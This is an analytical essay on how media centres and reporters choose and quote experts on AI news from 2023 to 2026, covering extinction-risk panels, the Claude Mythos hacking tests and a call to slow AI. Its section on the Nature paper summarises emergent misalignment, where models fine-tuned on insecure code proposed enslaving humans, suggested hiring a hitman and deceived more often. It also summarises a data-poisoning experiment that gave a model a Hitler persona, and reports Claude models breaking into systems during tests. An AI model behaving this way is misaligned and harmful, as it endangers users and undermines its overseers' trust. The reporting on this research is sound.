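Quoting equal numbers of experts from each side led American newspapers into false balance on climate change. The practice is less dangerous on AI, because researchers are more divided, but whether it is fair depends on the exact question. The median estimate in the AI Impacts survey was 5 per cent, so a roughly even panel would suit the question of whether the chance is at least 5 per cent, but would be absurd for the question of whether AI will kill us all. Equal numbers also require two real sides, and Bentley and Mirjalili would have ended up on opposite ones.

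To choose a panel in proportion to expert opinion, editors would need a survey that asked the panel's question, and none of these did. Going by the UCL figure, 84 per cent of randomly chosen panels of five would include nobody whose main worry is existential risk. Going by AI Impacts, two or three of the five should put the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment at 5 per cent or more. Editors would also have to decide whether ethicists and social scientists belong to the field, a choice that could have determined the result of The Conversation's vote.

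Printing the survey figure, with its wording, next to the panel would be easier. Shafiabady did something like this in her own answer. The Conversation's introduction instead cited one man, Geoffrey Hinton, who puts the chance of extinction within three decades at 10 to 20 per cent. Editors find it hard to resist a single striking number from a well-known or well-placed person. In September 2026, CBS News ran the headline *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*.

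Weighting by evidence is the best rule where there is evidence. An editor in October 2025 could have checked whether AI progress was slowing, as Snoswell believed, by comparing successive models' results on the same tests. Nobody can check the odds of extinction that way, so an editor would have to judge the arguments, which is what the experts were there to do. Shafiabady's case rested partly on other people's opinions, including the 2023 extinction statement and a declaration by governments. Mirjalili at least named a route, from AI weapons to an arms race to a world war, but didn't explain why civilisation couldn't survive such a war.

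The answers mix types of claim, so a single rule won't work for a whole article. The space given to each view of what AI can do now should depend on the evidence. For the odds of a disaster, the survey results and their wording are a better guide than any five people. Equal space suits policy proposals such as Shafiabady's enforceable "red lines" and Mirjalili's limits on military AI, as it does remedies for climate change. Editors could also replace the yes-or-no question with more exact ones, such as how likely each expert thinks extinction is this century and what would change their mind. The wording would still affect the numbers, but with those questions Coghlan and Shafiabady could have found out whether they disagreed.

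## Judging technical results: emergent misalignment and Claude Mythos, 2026

Researchers can test what a particular AI model does, though nobody can test whether AI will cause human extinction. Two stories in 2026 depended on such tests. In January, *Nature* published an experiment in which models trained to write insecure code also began to recommend murder. In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at finding and exploiting software flaws to release to the public. Commentators on the *Nature* paper could read the method and download the data, while most commentators on Mythos had only what Anthropic chose to publish.

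### Insecure code and advice on murder

*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in fine-tuning, which means giving a finished model extra training on a particular task. The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every sample answer contained a security hole and no warning about it. Afterwards the model wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time, as expected. The researchers then asked it eight questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and had another copy of GPT-4o score the answers for harm. About 20 per cent of the answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original model. One proposed that AI should enslave humans, and another suggested that a user who was tired of their husband hire a hitman. The rate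 rose to about 50 per cent with the stronger GPT-4.1, while weaker models hardly showed the effect. The researchers call this emergent misalignment.

They also trained models on secure code, on complying with harmful requests, and on the same insecure code in conversations where the user had asked for it, for example to teach a class. None of these models showed the same broad misalignment. The researchers therefore suspect that the intent implied by the training examples matters, not only the code. They did not establish why the misalignment occurs, and cautioned that their test questions may not predict how much harm a model could do in practice.

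Outsiders could check nearly all of this. The data and code were online, and two of the models, from the Chinese company Alibaba, were free to download. Other groups had already reproduced the effect. A first version of the paper had been public since February 2025, so a commentator asked for a quote in January 2026 could have known the work for eleven months.

### Seven commentators for four centres

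The New Zealand Science Media Centre's *"Bad behaviour" begets "bad behaviour" in AI* has two comments from Wellington and two gathered by the German centre. Science Media Centre Spain's *Study warns that misaligned AI models can spread harmful behaviours* (2026) has three more. It is time-stamped 17:00 on 14 January, the day the paper came out, so the Spanish staff probably collected them under embargo. Mew's *AIs behaving badly*, from the Australian centre, reprints the two Wellington comments beside the publisher's press release. The UK centre does not seem to have issued a roundup on the paper.

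| Commentator | Post | Centre | What the comment dealt with | Declared interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andrew Lensen | Senior lecturer in AI, Victoria University of Wellington | New Zealand, Australia | Meaning; policy (testing standards, legislation) | Co-director of LensenMcGavin AI |
| Simon McCallum | Senior lecturer in computer science, Victoria University of Wellington | New Zealand, Australia | Meaning | Work with the Labour Party on ethical use of AI; AI consultancy |
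| Paul Röttger | Departmental lecturer, Oxford Internet Institute | Germany, New Zealand | Method; meaning | None |
| Dorothea Kolossa | Professor of electronic systems of medical engineering, Technical University of Berlin | Germany, New Zealand | Method; meaning; how to monitor models | None |
| Carlos Carrasco-Farré | Lecturer, Toulouse Business School, with a doctorate in management sciences | Spain | Method; meaning | None |
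| Pablo Haya Coll | Researcher in computational linguistics, Autonomous University of Madrid | Spain | Meaning | No reply |
| Josep Curto | Director of a master's degree in business intelligence and big data, Open University of Catalonia | Spain | Method; meaning; policy (the EU's AI Act, company testing) | No reply |

Nobody on this list guessed at the researchers' motives, whereas several commentators in May 2023 had guessed at the signatories'. Having a paper to discuss probably helped, and the questions may have helped too. The New Zealand staff asked for comments on the finding and its implications, and neither Wellington commentator discussed the method. Curto answered fixed questions, the first of which was whether the study rests on solid data and methods. A centre that wants reporters to hear about method can apparently get experts to discuss it by asking them about it.

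Job titles were a poor guide to the quality of the comments. Kolossa works in medical engineering, but she gave one of the two most detailed comments on method. She also told reporters about a related experiment from the same group, in which a model acquired another model's preference for owls from number sequences alone.

### Marking the comments against the paper

Anyone with the paper can check the comments against it. Carrasco-Farré gave the two rates correctly and drew a useful distinction between people who use ordinary chatbots, for whom he judged the risk low, and organisations that fine-tune models or buy fine-tuned ones. Haya Coll wrote that the researchers had observed the behaviour in GPT-4o and one of the Alibaba models in up to half of cases. The rate for GPT-4o was 20 per cent, and the higher figure was for GPT-4.1. The paper's abstract names GPT-4o and the Alibaba model in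 the same sentence as the higher figure, so someone working from it could easily make this mistake.

Curto made a further error when he told reporters that models can learn to "pretend" to be aligned while planning responses that serve a harmful goal. Betley and colleagues found that their fine-tuned models were more likely to deceive, but they described the misbehaviour as diffuse and not directed at any goal, and saw this as one way it differed from other kinds of misalignment.

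McCallum explained the finding clearly and then applied it to a case outside the paper. He said Elon Musk's chatbot Grok had called itself "MechaHitler" in 2025 because it had been retrained. xAI, which makes Grok, blamed a change to the chatbot's instructions, not the underlying model. McCallum's comparison may still help readers understand the idea, but it is the part of his comment that a reporter would most need to check.

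Röttger was the most careful about how much the finding matters. He gave three reasons for calm: well-intentioned fine-tuning hardly ever produces the effect, people with bad intentions can already make models misbehave, and companies that sell fine-tuning screen out malicious uses. The control experiments support the first. The study is some evidence against the third, because GPT-4o is a commercial model and the researchers fine-tuned it on 6,000 examples of insecure code. OpenAI may have tightened its screening since.

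Later work has also weakened the first reason, without overturning it. Owain Evans, the paper's senior author, told 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that runs a podcast, that the original set-up was "somewhat artificial, contrived", but he thinks the effect can arise by accident. Zershaaneh Qureshi, who interviewed him in mid-2026, described a newer experiment that trained a model on harmless-looking facts about a person, such as his favourite soup or composer. The model inferred that the person was Hitler and began to identify as him. Qureshi thought the data would have passed a very thorough safety audit. Because researchers built that data on purpose, the experiment is better evidence that screening can fail than that Röttger was wrong to say "rarely by accident".

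Afonin, Andriianov and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning*, produced broad misalignment without fine-tuning, by putting narrow bad examples in the prompt. This slightly narrows Carrasco-Farré's distinction, though most chatbot users don't start by entering a list of bad answers.

### A model that outsiders could not use

Anthropic announced Mythos on 7 April. It reported that the model had found thousands of vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Its 245-page *System Card* (2026) described a "striking leap" in the model's test scores. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave access only to a group of companies, including Microsoft, Google and JPMorgan Chase, so that they could repair their own software first.

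Outsiders could read the system card but could not repeat its tests or inspect most of the flaws. In the University of Queensland's *Claude Mythos and Project Glasswing* (2026), published that month, academics pointed out that Anthropic was keeping more than 99 per cent of the flaws secret because nobody had repaired them yet. They thought this responsible, since publishing an unrepaired flaw helps attackers, but it also meant that the public had to take a great deal on trust. The academics needed less access to get this right than other early commentators needed for their claims.

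Reporters still needed quotes, and they found people with very different kinds of knowledge.

| Commentator | Field | Main comment | Evidence within reach at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gary Marcus | Cognitive science; a long-standing critic of AI hype | Overblown: an easy test, and only an incremental gain | Anthropic's documents; other people's trials of open models |
| Yann LeCun | Machine learning | "Drama": smaller or cheaper models could do much the same | Anthropic's documents; trials of open models |
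| Claudia Plattner, head of Germany's cyber security agency | Government cyber defence | Significant consequences for the cyber threat | The agency's contact with Anthropic |
| Sven Herpig, of the think tank interface | Security policy | Surprised by the speed; attackers may gain once the model is public | Anthropic's documents |
| Peter Swire, Georgia Institute of Technology | Cyber security and privacy | Serious, but likely harm is far below the worst case | The UK government's test results |
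| Ciaran Martin, University of Oxford | Former head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre | "A big deal", but not the end of the world | The UK government's test results |
| John Macpherson, Ross Phillipson, Ben Di Marco and David Rudduck | Risk advice, technology law, risk consulting, cybercrime | Part wake-up call, part marketing; no need to panic yet | Anthropic's documents; the UK government's test results |

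Marcus published his comment himself, in *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement … was overblown*, the day after the announcement. Plattner's comes from a news agency report, *Germany's cyber agency alarmed by AI tool from the US* (2026), and Herpig's from French and German interviews listed in interface's *Claude Mythos' impact on Cybersecurity*. Swire and Martin spoke to a magazine for Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic's unreleased AI model*, and the four advisers to an Australian business site for Capital Brief's *Mythos or fact?*

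It is reasonable to ask a technology lawyer about Mythos if the question is what a company owes its customers after a breach. Capital Brief asked whether the model raised the bar on data protection, which is close to these advisers' work. But a law degree or a career in risk advice doesn't help someone judge whether Anthropic was exaggerating, which is a question about an existing system. Marcus and LeCun know far more about how such models work, but they had no more access to Mythos than the lawyers had, and their confidence came from what they already believed about language models.

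The specialists with direct experience worked at the companies in Project Glasswing, which were using the model on their own code. They weren't disinterested either, since Anthropic had set aside up to $100 million in free credits for the project.

### What the UK's AI Security Institute found

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models, was in a better position to judge Claude Mythos than any of the commentators, because Anthropic had given it access and its staff had run comparable hacking tests on AI models since 2023. AISI published its results on 13 April, six days after the announcement, according to MLex's *Claude Mythos a 'step up' from previous AI models, UK regulator finds* (2026).

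AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* covers two kinds of test. In capture-the-flag exercises, a model has to break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos succeeded on 73 per cent of the expert-level exercises. No model could complete any of these before April 2025. For the second kind, which simulates a whole attack, AISI built a practice company network in which an attacker must complete 32 steps to take full control, which it estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to finish, in three of ten attempts, and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

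AISI's staff were just as specific about the limits. Their test networks had no defenders on duty and little defensive software, and models were not penalized for setting off alarms. They concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended networks once inside, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. Mythos also failed a second simulation, of an industrial control system, though it got stuck on the ordinary office computers before reaching the industrial part.

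Later commentators had test results they could check. Martin compared the test with a striker scoring against the world's worst goalkeeper, which fairly conveys what AISI had reported about the missing defences. *That Mythos Moment*, a briefing from the law firm Stephenson Harwood, is mostly an accurate summary of the test by people who are not security researchers. However, its claim that AISI had "debunked extreme fears" is too strong, because AISI's staff had left open what Mythos could do to a defended network.

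A month later, part of the April evaluation was out of date. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos finished the company network in six of ten attempts and the industrial one in three of ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished the company network in three of ten. Ten attempts can't distinguish two models very well. If Mythos and GPT-5.5 were equally good at the company network simulation, a gap at least that wide would still appear by chance about a quarter of the time.

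### Which early comments held up

By June there was enough public evidence for a proper review, and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, published *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It separated two skills that Anthropic had announced together, finding a flaw in software and exploiting it, which means building an attack that uses the flaw.

The early sceptics were wrong about Mythos's ability to exploit flaws. Epoch's staff combined about fifteen security tests and put Mythos roughly seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a plausible range of three to thirteen months, and GPT-5.5 about three months ahead. Thorsten Holz of the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy and his colleagues assembled 898 real flaws and asked models to turn each into a working attack. According to the Max Planck Society's *Claude Mythos, ChatGPT-5.5 and cybersecurity*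 (2026), Mythos managed 157, GPT-5.5 managed 120, and Claude Opus 4.6, the next best, only 15. Mythos's more than tenfold lead over Opus 4.6 contradicts Marcus's description of it as "incrementally better" than recent models. Swire's remark that Mythos would make it easier to turn a known flaw into an attack has held up very well, unlike the view he reported among many cybersecurity professors that it was "pretty much more of the same".

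Marcus and LeCun's judgments held up better on finding flaws. A security start-up had shown that some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had publicised. Mythos found only one minor flaw in curl, a widely used and heavily checked piece of software, and raised four false alarms. The leader of the programmers who maintain curl saw no evidence that it found problems better than earlier tools. Serious flaws reported by 21 large organisations rose to well over double the 2025 level in April and May, but Project Glasswing had also paid for much more searching. Epoch's staff concluded that the size of the advance in finding flaws was unclear. They thought Mythos's advantage lay more in raising fewer false alarms and judging better which flaws were serious. Specialists still disagree. Analysts at the policy institute IAPS described finding unknown flaws as the model's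 most significant advance in *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*.

LeCun's point about cheaper models doesn't apply to exploiting flaws, either. At the German centre's May briefing, Holz said that only one of the open models his team had tried, from the Chinese company Z.ai, could build any working attacks.

Marcus also objected that Anthropic had tested Mythos with "sandboxing" turned off. Sandboxing confines a program so that an attacker who breaks into it can't reach the rest of the computer. This was a good point to raise on the first day, and Holz's team later found that models did worse with protections switched on. But the lack of sandboxing doesn't fully explain the result, since Mythos was also far ahead on one of Epoch's tests that leaves the standard protections in place.

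Some commentators argued, with evidence, that GPT-5.5 was as good as Mythos. Epoch's staff found that several published scores came from an early version of Mythos, which performed about as well as GPT-5.5, and that other tests had become too easy to distinguish the two models. An outsider reading those scores was unlikely to notice either problem.

The word "overblown" also covered more than one claim. Reuters' *Fears of unfettered hacking spurred by Anthropic's Mythos AI model overstated* (2026) reported in May that security specialists had reacted more calmly than governments. Three weeks later, Epoch's staff decided that the model's abilities were not just hype. Both can be right, because a model can be much better at building attacks without causing a wave of them in its first month, especially while its maker restricts who can use it. Martin's judgement, a "big deal" that was "unlikely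 to prove to be the end of the world", fits both reports and the later incidents in which Claude models broke into three organisations' systems during tests, mostly by simple means. Herpig's worry about a public release is harder to judge, because the related model that Anthropic released to everyone in June, Claude Fable 5, had extra safeguards, according to HLTH's *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

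As in 2023, several commentators discussed motives, this time with slightly more evidence. Holz noted that Anthropic was planning to sell shares to the public and thought its warning was probably both publicity and a response to a real danger. Swire added that security companies and corporate security chiefs also have reason to stress the worst case. Risk advisers may have the same motive, although those Capital Brief called were telling clients not to panic. A motive to exaggerate is a good reason to look for independent tests, but nobody can use it to predict their results. Marcus wrote that he felt "we were played", but tests of the model's ability to exploit flaws mostly supported Anthropic.

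### Asking who has used the model

Science media centres had a smaller part in the Mythos story than in the January one. The New Zealand centre's archive page, Science Media Centre's *Large Language Models (LLMs)*, lists the roundup on emergent misalignment but none on Mythos. The German centre held its briefing, Science Media Center Germany's *Wie verändert künstliche Intelligenz Cybersicherheit?* (2026), on 13 May, five weeks after the announcement. That is slow for expert reaction, but by then AISI had published its first test and Holz's team had results. The panel's expertise also closely matched the subject. Holz works on computer security, Konrad Rieck on machine learning and security, and Jonas Geiping on making AI models safe.

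Rieck's answer was more useful to reporters than a verdict on hype. He argued that finding flaws helps defenders, since the flaws exist anyway, while exploiting them mainly helps attackers. But a working attack also helps defenders by proving that a reported flaw is real. He thought attackers had a modest advantage for the time being and that software would probably be safer once its makers had dealt with the wave of newly discovered flaws.

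The moderator, Samantha Hofmann, then asked Holz whether the models he had tested were the ones the public could not use. He confirmed that they were and said his team had no direct access to them. The researchers had developed the test with partners including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and staff at Anthropic and OpenAI then ran it and shared the results for analysis. This is better evidence than a press release because academics helped design the test and analysed the results, but it is weaker than AISI's evidence because the companies helped develop the test and ran it themselves. Holz was open about the arrangement, but it came out in answer to a follow-up question, which a reporter working from a two-line emailed comment would have had no chance to ask. Centres already ask commentators to declare money and memberships. When a company is withholding a model, they could also ask whether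 the commentator has used it and, if not, whose tests the comment relies on.

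## From centre to news story: the call to slow AI, September 2026

In September 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies called for the industry to slow down. In July, staff from rival companies had signed a statement asking Washington to support an international effort to "pace" AI development. They did not want any company to slow down yet, according to Fortune (2026), but they warned about AI systems that might design their own successors faster than people could control them. On 6 September OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that racing ahead at all costs seemed absurd. Two days later Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced he was leaving and accused Anthropic and OpenAI of acting irresponsibly. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quoted both men.

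On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay with a three-part plan. According to TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk seemed to agree with him. President Trump refused to give up America's lead over China, and a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson complained of "fearmongering".

Amodei's essay contained an argument that outside experts could examine, unlike the extinction statement of 2023. He thought that an extra year or two of alignment work, before models reached critical abilities, could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. He also promised that Anthropic would give outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access to its systems.

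### Three questions from Wellington

At 10:11 on Tuesday 15 September the New Zealand centre published a Q&A on the story. Tribe (2026), in *Should we put the brakes on AI?*, introduced it with a short account of the chief executives' call, the recent hacking incidents and Coxon's resignation. The centre's staff put these questions to local academics:

1. Is a global agreement to slow AI achievable, how would it work, and what precedents are there?
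2. How does New Zealand compare with other countries in its use of AI and its concerns about harm?
3. "Amidst all of the noise, what should we be focusing on?"

The title was about whether to slow AI down, but the first question was about whether countries could agree to do so. Staff did not ask whether the danger was real or whether Amodei's plan would reduce it, though these claims about future systems had made the call news. The second question moved the subject to New Zealand, and the word "noise" in the third suggested that the main story might be a distraction.

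Andrew Lensen of Victoria University of Wellington, who had also commented on emergent misalignment in January, answered first. He wrote that he would love to see a global agreement but found it hard to imagine in the current political climate. He compared it with climate treaties, which he thought had mostly disappointed, and with the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, which worked because there was a clear alternative and action cost much less. In answer to the third question, he proposed a New Zealand AI institute to oversee how the country uses AI.

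The questions clearly influenced what he wrote about. In November 2023, the centre asked for comments on a British summit about the most advanced AI systems, and Lensen began by supporting that focus (Science Media Centre, *AI Safety Summit in the UK*, 2023). But the questions don't explain why he brought up an institute, because staff had not mentioned one. He had already told The Spinoff, a New Zealand news site, in August that setting up an AI office was an "obvious" move, and an open question let him repeat the idea.

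Commentators can also challenge the focus of a story. Cassandra Mudgway, who teaches law at the University of Canterbury, answered the question about a global agreement, then warned against centring the conversation about safety on the most advanced models. She was more concerned about sexualised deepfakes, which already harm people.

The national angle is defensible. The centre serves New Zealand reporters, and nobody it called was building the models in question, so local academics could say more about local law than about Anthropic's training methods. Manhire (2026) took up the same national question two days later in *What could NZ do better as the clouds of AI apocalypse circle*. But the centre could also have asked its sister centres about the danger itself, as it had in July when it borrowed comments from Australia.

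### What IT Brief changed

By 12:55 the same day, 2 hours and 44 minutes after the Q&A appeared, IT Brief New Zealand had a story by its publisher, Sean Mitchell. IT Brief is a news site for people who manage companies' technology. *New Zealand academics call for AI office as fears grow* (Mitchell, 2026) has three subheadings, "Global limits", "New Zealand stance" and "Call for office", which follow the centre's three questions in order. The headline came from the answers to the last question.

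Mitchell printed every sentence of Lensen's first two answers, though with small changes inside the quotation marks.

| Lensen in the centre's text | Lensen in IT Brief | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| New Zealanders are "the most distrusting and worried about AI globally" | "among the most distrusting and worried" | A weaker claim, and easier to defend |
| "the systemic change that we deserve" | "the systemic change we need" | Changes a complaint about fairness into one about necessity |
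| "to try and push for change" | "to push for change" | Slightly more confident |
| "among the highest-uses of AI like Claude" | "among the highest users of AI tools like Claude" | Corrects a slip |

Mitchell may not have introduced all of these differences. The centre edited its page at 14:42 that day, after the story appeared, so he may have worked from an earlier version. Most of the differences look like ordinary tidying, and none reverses Lensen's meaning. The first matters, though, because "the most" and "among the most" give readers different ideas of how New Zealand compares with other countries.

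Tidying the language also doesn't ensure that the claims are accurate. Both versions include Lensen's statement that the world had missed the Paris Agreement's aim of limiting warming to 1.5°C. That aim concerns average temperatures over many years, so a few very hot years don't show that it has been missed, although the world was on course to miss it. Lensen, a lecturer in AI, was commenting on climate policy, and this sentence most needed checking.

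Mitchell's own sentences changed the academics' meaning more than his edits to their quotes did. He wrote that they thought New Zealand should "instead" focus on oversight at home, since a global pact would be hard to secure. But Lensen had written that he was not in favour of giving up, and wanted New Zealand to join other middle-sized countries in pushing for change. Mitchell described Kevin Shedlock, a computer science lecturer at the same university, as taking "a similar view", but Shedlock's view that "turning back the clock is unachievable" was much more final than Lensen's.

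Under "New Zealand stance", Mitchell introduced Lensen's second answer with "the academics described" and did not name him, so his opinion that distrust of AI is a good thing appears to belong to the whole group.

Mitchell introduced all four academics without mentioning the centre. He was under no obligation to, and the *Daily Mail* had not credited the London centre in 2023 either. Other New Zealand outlets have given credit. In 2025, *An AI nothingburger and X chief groks out*, an ITP column for IT professionals, quoted Lensen with the words "he told the Science Media Centre". That credit lets a reader look up the full answers and the questions behind them. Without it, "New Zealand academics have called for a national AI office" sounds like a joint appeal, when each academic had answered a press office's questions.

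### A call made a year earlier

The academics had got together earlier, in 2025, when Lensen, Mudgway, Shedlock and Alistair Knott, the fourth academic in Mitchell's story, all wrote or signed an open letter to the prime minister and the leader of the opposition. The letter called for a bipartisan effort to create a national body to oversee AI.

| Commentator | Field | Main point in September 2026 | Claim type | Role in the 2025 letter | Interest declared in an earlier roundup |
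|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andrew Lensen, Victoria University of Wellington | Artificial intelligence | A global slowdown is desirable but unlikely; New Zealand needs an AI institute | Policy; other people's motives | Author | Co-director of an AI consultancy |
| Kevin Shedlock, Victoria University of Wellington | Computer science | It is too late to turn back; the country should attend to trust and to its obligations to Māori | Policy | Signatory | None |
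| Cassandra Mudgway, University of Canterbury | Law | Regulate the harms that AI already causes, such as deepfakes | Present social harm; policy | Author | None |
| Alistair Knott, Victoria University of Wellington | Artificial intelligence | New Zealand lacks the national institutions that now shape AI policy abroad | Policy | Signatory | In a group applying for government AI funding |

All four made policy claims. Mudgway's field fits her claim most closely. A year earlier she had explained to the centre that a New Zealand offence covering intimate recordings requires the victim to have been somewhere private, and a deepfake involves no such place. Knott also had first-hand experience, since he co-leads an international project on governing social media and had argued that the lack of an AI safety institute kept New Zealand out of some important discussions.

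Lensen's remark about motives is less well supported. He suggested being "a bit sceptical" of technology "oligarchs" who might be promoting the story for marketing or to keep out competitors. He hedged this well, but Coxon, whose warning helped start the story, had just left his company and was criticising it, so marketing doesn't explain why he spoke out.

The call for an AI office had already been reported by 15 September. In July, after Australia announced an Office of AI, Knott had opened his comment in the Science Media Centre's *Should NZ copy Australia’s ‘Office of AI’?* by saying that New Zealand needed one too. *Should New Zealand Follow Australia’s Lead on AI?*, from the Māori news service Waatea News, put the experts' call for a national AI office in its headline and credited the centre. On 9 September the opposition Labour party promised an AI office if it won that year's election,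 and IT Brief republished RNZ's report of the promise, *Labour promises to set up AI regulator, copyright rules if elected* (2026).

The headline was therefore accurate, but the phrase "as fears grow" made an ongoing campaign look like a response to that week's events. The headline also appeared six days after a party had adopted the same idea. The letter's authors had wanted support from both main parties, but in an election year a reader could easily have thought the academics were backing one of them.

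The word "office" also covers more than one proposal. In July, Knott distinguished calls for a body to regulate the government's own use of AI, which his group recommended in 2019, from calls for an AI safety institute to develop policy on the most powerful models. The two bodies would need different staff, and only the institute has much to do with Amodei's essay.

### When the signatories are the panel

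The centre's Q&A of September 2025 was about the letter itself. More than twenty experts had signed it, and according to the New Zealand Science Media Centre's *AI experts call for more regulation*, staff put their questions to "the authors and some of the signatories". Three authors and five signatories answered. In the London roundup on the extinction statement, by contrast, none of the ten commentators had signed the statement.

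The questions also took the letter's case for granted. Staff asked what could happen if New Zealand did not regulate AI, and how urgent regulation was. Lensen replied that without regulation "Kiwis will suffer". Nobody was there to defend the government's preference for a light touch, or to say that existing law was good enough.

The centre was open about this. It filed the comments as an "Expert Q&A" rather than an "Expert Reaction", and a note under each name on the public page gave that person's part in the letter. The eight did not all want the same thing. Chris McGavin, who co-wrote the letter, was open to a separate AI Act, while Knott thought the country didn't need one that tried to govern how multinational companies develop AI. Joshua Yuvaraj, a law lecturer at Auckland, set out permissive, restrictive and wait-and-see approaches and warned that badly informed rules could hold back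 innovation. Reporters could learn from the Q&A what the signatories thought and how far they differed, but not what their colleagues thought of the letter.

The timing made the centre part of the letter's launch. The reporters' version of the Science Media Centre's *AI experts call for more regulation in NZ* (2025) shows when staff last updated each comment. Seven of the eight were last updated on 28 August, four days before the centre published the Q&A, and a note to reporters at the end said that the letter "will go live" on a website. A media centre usually collects comments under embargo from outside experts, but here it was collecting them from the campaigners themselves.

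The reporters' version also wrongly repeats Lensen's declaration, that he co-directs the consultancy LensenMcGavin AI, under all eight names. A reporter might have concluded that a law lecturer in Auckland ran a consultancy in Wellington. The error also hid the declaration of Michael Daubs, who teaches media studies at the University of Otago. He had told the centre that he worked on digital policy for a government department until January 2025, but reporters could see this only on the public page. McGavin's entry on that page lists "No conflicts of interest" under a job title that names the consultancy he directs. An AI consultancy might well gain from new rules that its clients would need help to follow.

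### Six roundups out of seven

The New Zealand Science Media Centre's *artificial intelligence* archive lists seven roundups and Q&As between November 2023 and September 2026. Lensen commented in at least six of them, on the British summit, the government's AI strategy, his own letter, the emergent misalignment paper, Australia's Office of AI and the call to slow AI.

Lensen commented on the emergent misalignment paper as an AI lecturer discussing AI research. On the other five subjects he commented mostly on policy, where he is also a campaigner. Campaigning is a legitimate role for an academic. New Zealand law gives academics a role as society's critic and conscience, and Lensen won an award in 2026 for performing it. Scoop's *Debating The Future Of AI And Entrepreneurship Wins Academics Critic And Conscience* (2026) describes his work as getting the government and the public to understand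 the urgent need to manage how AI is rolled out.

The centre's rules forbid staff to choose people by their stance, and his repeated appearances don't show that they did. He is qualified and evidently answers quickly, and a small country has few AI lecturers to call. But the effect on coverage can be much the same as if they had, because reporters who use the centre hear the case for regulation from the same person each time. In 2025 a note under his name identified him as the letter's author. The September 2026 Q&A has no such note, although he asks for much the same thing in his answer to the third question. With a one-line note, Mitchell could have written that the academics were renewing a call.

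### TechRadar and Channel NewsAsia

Outside New Zealand, reporters covering the call to slow AI asked other kinds of people. TechRadar, a technology site with a business readership, promised on 14 September to "ask the experts", and began with John Strand, who owns Black Hills Information Security, and Ryan McCurdy, a vice-president at the software company Liquibase. Each comment appears as a block of text under a name and job title, which suggests that the comments arrived by email, probably from the companies' publicists. It is harder to see how TechRadar got its comments than how the New Zealand centre did, because the centre keeps its questions on a public page.

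Strand told TechRadar that until that weekend he had leaned towards thinking the calls were "purely performative". He then decided that the motive hardly mattered, because neither the United States nor China would stop while the other kept going. He compared the moment with 1950, when the physicist Leó Szilárd described a cobalt bomb that could make the Earth uninhabitable, to show where the technology might lead. As a security specialist, Strand knows a good deal about what AI can do to computer networks, but he was commenting on relations between great powers. TechRadar's page title, which refers to experts questioning the "validity" of a slowdown, is slightly inaccurate, because Strand doubted that a slowdown would hold, not that it would be wise.

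The Singapore broadcaster CNA, formerly Channel NewsAsia, published an explainer the next evening, *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026). Its summary leads with an unnamed expert's view that slowing the AI race could be even harder than negotiating the nuclear treaties of the Cold War. Mudgway had used the same history to make nearly the opposite point. She thought a global agreement would be difficult, but said that countries had managed to limit nuclear technology in a similarly tense period.

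In all three outlets, an expert compared AI with nuclear weapons, and the comparison supported both hope and doubt. To judge between them, a reporter would need to know how inspectors verified the nuclear treaties and whether anyone could verify a limit on training AI models. Strand's trade and Mudgway's work on deepfakes don't equip them to answer these questions. An arms control specialist could answer the first, and an engineer who knows how companies train large models could answer the second.

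## Who is quoted in AI news

Most of the commentators in the cases from 2023 to 2026 were academics, because science media centres and university press offices mainly have academics to offer. But most AI news does not pass through either kind of office. Researchers who count sources across whole newspapers usually find that people from companies are quoted most often.

*An Industry-Led Debate* (Brennen and Nielsen, 2018), whose count later studies build on, examined eight months of AI coverage in six mainstream UK outlets. Nearly 60 per cent of the articles were about industry's new products, announcements and initiatives. About a third of the sources came from industry, most of them chief executives or other senior managers, and about 17 per cent were academics. Industry supplied six times as many sources as government. Elon Musk's name appeared in 12 per cent of the articles.

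The Reuters Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*, which announced the findings, reports the one-third figure as a share of articles. The researchers later gave it as a share of unique sources. A story with one company source and four academics counts fully towards the first figure but only one-fifth towards the second.

### Ten academics with most of the mentions

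A year later, Brennen, Schulz and colleagues (2019), in *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?*, looked more closely at the academics. They searched Google Scholar for people with a university email address who listed their field as AI, machine learning, deep learning or neural networks, and took the 150 most cited in the UK and the 150 most cited in the US. They dropped one person whose data was unreliable, leaving 299. They then searched a news database for each name together with AI keywords, covering 34 British and 80 American outlets from 1980 to September 2019.

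The ten most mentioned academics accounted for 77 per cent of mentions in the UK and 70 per cent in the US. More than half of the academics in each country had no mentions. Academic standing seemed to make little difference, since the ten most cited academics in the UK had 27 per cent of the group's citations but 7.5 per cent of its mentions.

Most mentions went to academics who also had paid work at a for-profit company. Among the British academics, 20 had such work and received 57 per cent of the mentions; among the Americans, 29 did and received 72 per cent. To separate the effect of company work from other influences, Brennen and colleagues fitted a negative binomial regression, a model for counts that vary a great deal from person to person. Each factor in the model multiplies a person's expected number of mentions when the other factors stay the same.

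| Factor | Multiplier, UK | Multiplier, US |
|---|---|---|
| Paid work at a company | 34.6 | 20.6 |
| Each extra year since first publication | 1.07 | 1.08 |
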